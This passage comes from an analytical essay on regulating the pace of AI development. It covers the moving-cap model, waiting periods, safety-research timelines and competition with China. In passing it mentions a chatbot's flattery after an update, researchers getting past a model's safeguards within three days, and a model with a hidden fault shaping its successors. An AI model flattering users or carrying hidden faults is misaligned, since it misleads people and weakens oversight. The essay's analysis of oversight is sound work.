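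### How an ideal speed limit works

As in Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 model, the company may know more than the regulator about whether a technology is harmful. It is also more eager to expand than society would be, because others may bear part of the harm or the company may capture an outsized share of the gains. The new model adds time by having the company choose the technology's scale in each period, which it can never reduce.

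The regulator may tax the company, subsidise it or impose a cap. It wants the policy with the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however eager it is. To find that policy, the regulator works out how it would run the technology itself using only public evidence. It plans a scale *l* for each period, never lower than the one before, to maximise the expected value of

*V*(*μ*₁, *l*₁) + *βV*(*μ*₂, *l*₂) + *β*²*V*(*μ*₃, *l*₃) + …

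Here *V* is society's expected payoff in one period, *μ* is the probability that the technology is beneficial given what people know at that point, and *β* is a number below 1 that gives later payoffs less weight. The regulator then uses its own plan as the company's cap. The company pays nothing for staying below the cap and may not exceed it. The cap changes with the plan as use or the passage of time produces new public evidence.

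The first theorem is that this moving cap gives society the best worst-case guarantee. If the company knows nothing beyond the public evidence, no policy can do better than the regulator's own plan. The harder part of the proof shows that, under the cap, the company's private knowledge never makes the result worse than that plan. A company more eager than society will hold back only when it has good reason to, so society benefits when it does.

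A one-period example with invented numbers shows why. If the technology is beneficial, the company and society each gain 1 per unit of scale. If it is harmful, the company loses 2 per unit and society loses 6. Society therefore gains from expansion if the probability of harm is below one in seven, or about 14 percent, while the company gains if it is below one in three. Suppose public evidence puts the probability at 10 percent, so the cap allows expansion.

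If the company privately learns that the probability is 40 percent, it stops, which is best for society. If it learns that the probability is 20 percent, it expands even though this is worse for society, but a regulator relying on public evidence would have made the same choice. Like the 2024 quota, the cap holds back a company that has good news it cannot prove.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will still want to enforce its policy later. Many policies look sensible in advance, but the regulator is tempted to change them once the company has acted or new evidence has arrived. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the number of possible scales is finite, the moving cap is the only policy that both achieves the best guarantee and avoids this problem.

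For example, a regulator could combine the same cap with a subsidy that grows as a company approaches the cap. The subsidy might push the company to expand even after it had privately learned of a danger. The regulator would later do better by removing that incentive, so it would have no reason to keep its original promise.

The quota in Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 model limited how far a company could go, while the new cap also limits how soon it can get there. A waiting period is a crude version of this cap because it holds one use of an AI model at zero for a fixed time. Amodei's proposal comes closer to the ideal than Anthropic's 14-day experiment because an agency could lengthen the wait in response to evidence. To match the theory, even the 60-to-90-day version would need a rule for shortening the wait when the evidence was good.

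### Where the assumptions fail

The guarantee protects society against what the company secretly knows, but not against the regulator's mistakes. If the regulator greatly underestimates the danger at the start, it will set the cap too high, and an eager company will go right up to it. The regulator also needs to know how informative the public evidence is. It should raise the cap after a month without signs of trouble only if a dangerous technology would probably have shown some in that time.

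In the model, scale is a single number that the regulator can observe. Kaplan's figures show that AI is far from meeting this assumption. Measured by loss, o1 was only slightly ahead of GPT-4o, but it scored 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. A company could have made that larger jump while complying with a cap on changes in loss.

Anthropic's rule has a similar gap because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. A company that improved its research model in many small steps could argue that no single step was large enough to require a waiting period. The rule would close this gap if it compared each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period, instead of with the previous version.

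In reality, scale can also fall. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 for 19 days, so the assumption that scale cannot fall is too pessimistic for some uses of a hosted model. It is more realistic for AI research. Suppose a model with a hidden fault helps design its successor, which helps design the next one. If the company then finds the fault, switching off the first model does not remove its influence on the other two. It therefore makes more sense to apply a waiting period to research than to ordinary customer use, where companies can often reverse a release.

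In the model, the regulator must also be able to enforce the cap on a single company. Real regulators deal with several companies, some of them abroad. Within a country, embedded evaluators could check whether a company was using a new AI model in its research, though they would have to distinguish work on capabilities from work on safety. Much research serves both, and a company under pressure has an incentive to choose the more convenient label.

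### When the purpose is to build safeguards

Extra time can be valuable even if people learn nothing new about the danger, because they can use it to reduce the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to let a harmful technology become beneficial as researchers develop safeguards and governments write rules. This change may be slower when the technology is used at a larger scale. A moving cap is still the best policy, but the regulator must now plan for the safeguards as well as the evidence.

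Much then depends on how quickly safety research works. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines this by modeling a company that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a monthly limit on the risk of catastrophe and a limit on how long AI development will be delayed. The limit on delay matters if a rival might otherwise overtake the company.

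Gan distinguishes the risk of using a powerful model, which accumulates every month, from the risk of making a stronger one, which arises with each advance. Slowing down without improving safety can therefore increase the total risk. Suppose the current model carries a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe each month and the advance to the next one adds 5 percent. Taking six months to advance gives a total risk of about 8 percent, while taking a year gives about 11 percent. The extra six months reduce the risk only if people use them to make one of the models safer.

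Gan's main scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The final model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the monthly limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes 17.2 months.

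If a rival would need a year to catch up, the company has at most 30 months. Safety research must therefore be at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, since 17.2 is 57 percent of 30. Below that level, the company cannot keep both promises under any policy. The actual minimum is higher, because the company also needs computing power to develop the models.

One policy that can work is for a company to do only safety research at first and then follow the research path it would otherwise have taken. This relies on computing power doubling every six months, as it does in the scenario. A company that starts capability research a year late has four times as much computing power, so work that would have taken half of its computers a year earlier takes only an eighth. It can use the rest for safety research and serving customers.

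When safety research is just productive enough to fulfill both of the policy's promises, the policy lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two years. At the research productivity the scenario assumes, another version of the policy needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start and reduces the five-year loss to 4.1 percent.

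These figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including its estimate of a 75 percent risk at full speed. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so the percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts. When the policy schedules safety work is more informative, because work done before a dangerous advance protects every later model, while a pause afterwards comes too late to prevent the danger from that advance.

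### What 14 days or six weeks can buy

Two analyses have used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much Amodei's waiting periods would delay AI progress. Lifland, who works at the project, assumed that companies would apply the wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

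| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 days in Lifland's estimates | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The estimates do show that a 60-day wait is unlikely to provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, delaying superintelligence by one year would require a wait of nearly six months.

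A short wait could still be worthwhile if people found dangerous faults during it. Some faults do appear quickly. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days of the April 2025 update, and Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days. But both discoveries came after a public release, and a model that has just finished training may have no outside users for the next 14 days. Even a 90-day wait could end before outsiders finished a review as slow as METR's in October.

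Fourteen days also leave little time to build anything. In Gan's scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would reduce the danger by about 10 percent in 14 days and about 28 percent in six weeks. Anthropic also needs computing power for customers and other research, so its reductions would be much smaller.

The 14-day wait therefore provides a little information and almost no safeguards. It is most useful as practice for a longer wait, which Lifland also sees as a benefit. Anthropic calls it an experiment, and could make it a proper one by recording how many days after training it discovers each serious fault. Suppose it finds 40 faults in a year, 8 of them within 14 days and 30 within 90. A 90-day wait would have caught 22 more than the 14-day wait. If nearly all the faults appeared after 90 days, neither wait would help much without better tests.

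Anthropic should also decide in advance which results would extend the wait. If evidence of a serious fault appeared on day 13, the company might well hold the model back, but the 14-day rule does not currently require it to.

The six-week delay instead gives staff time to protect the weights and improve the training. It will reveal little about the model's behaviour, because Anthropic cannot test a model that it has not yet trained. Staff can plausibly make progress in six weeks on some security work, such as restricting who can copy the files, but better alignment is harder to achieve or confirm that quickly. Transferring more than 100 employees to safety work may matter more than the delay if they stay there after January.

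Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. These views are compatible, since a delay can reduce a company's lead while barely affecting when the technology becomes dangerous. Anthropic says it wants to meet a higher standard of alignment and security before it trains the next model. The delay will set a better precedent if the company waits until it has met that standard, even if that means starting later than January.

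### The cost of delay and rivals who do not wait

Delay can cause harm as irreversible as that of a disaster, because some people will die before a cure arrives. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

For a rough estimate of how much a delay must reduce risk to be justified, suppose a catastrophe would deprive the world of 100 years of AI's benefits, and that the benefits are the same every year. A delay of 37 days, which is the estimated effect of a 14-day wait, is then justified if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. A delay of 126 days needs a reduction of about 0.35 points. These reductions are small if the risk is several percent, but a wait that produces neither evidence nor safeguards will not achieve them.

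Critics disagree about whether such delays go too far or not far enough. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, warned before Amodei's essays that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that this would put the United States at a disadvantage to China, which would not accept the same limits. Häggström compares developing AI to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the only sensible response is to stop the car. He likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

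Sacks's warning about queues applies more to an approval system than to a waiting period, which has a known end unless an agency extends it. His point about China is more serious. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If a 60-day wait delayed American companies by four months and Chinese companies did not wait, the American companies could lose between half and all of that lead. A rival would gain somewhat less if it relied on copying the leader's advances.

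The companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. They would also have to prove that they had kept the agreement. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that earlier in 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Missiles, however, are easier to count than the uses of a model inside a data centre. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in the article, doubted that Anthropic really wanted to slow down.

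Amodei would address the China problem by continuing to restrict AI chip exports while seeking a safety agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. The lead is long enough for a 14-day wait, and probably for a six-week delay. But Amodei estimates that the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and he wants an extra year or two. By his figures, the United States cannot provide that much time on its own unless it first widens its lead.

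Lifland thinks safety will require many years of slowdown, so he would go further, pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. This plan depends on the pausing country being able to restart before a rival takes the lead, so it would need a reliable estimate of the rival's progress and a deadline for deciding whether to resume.
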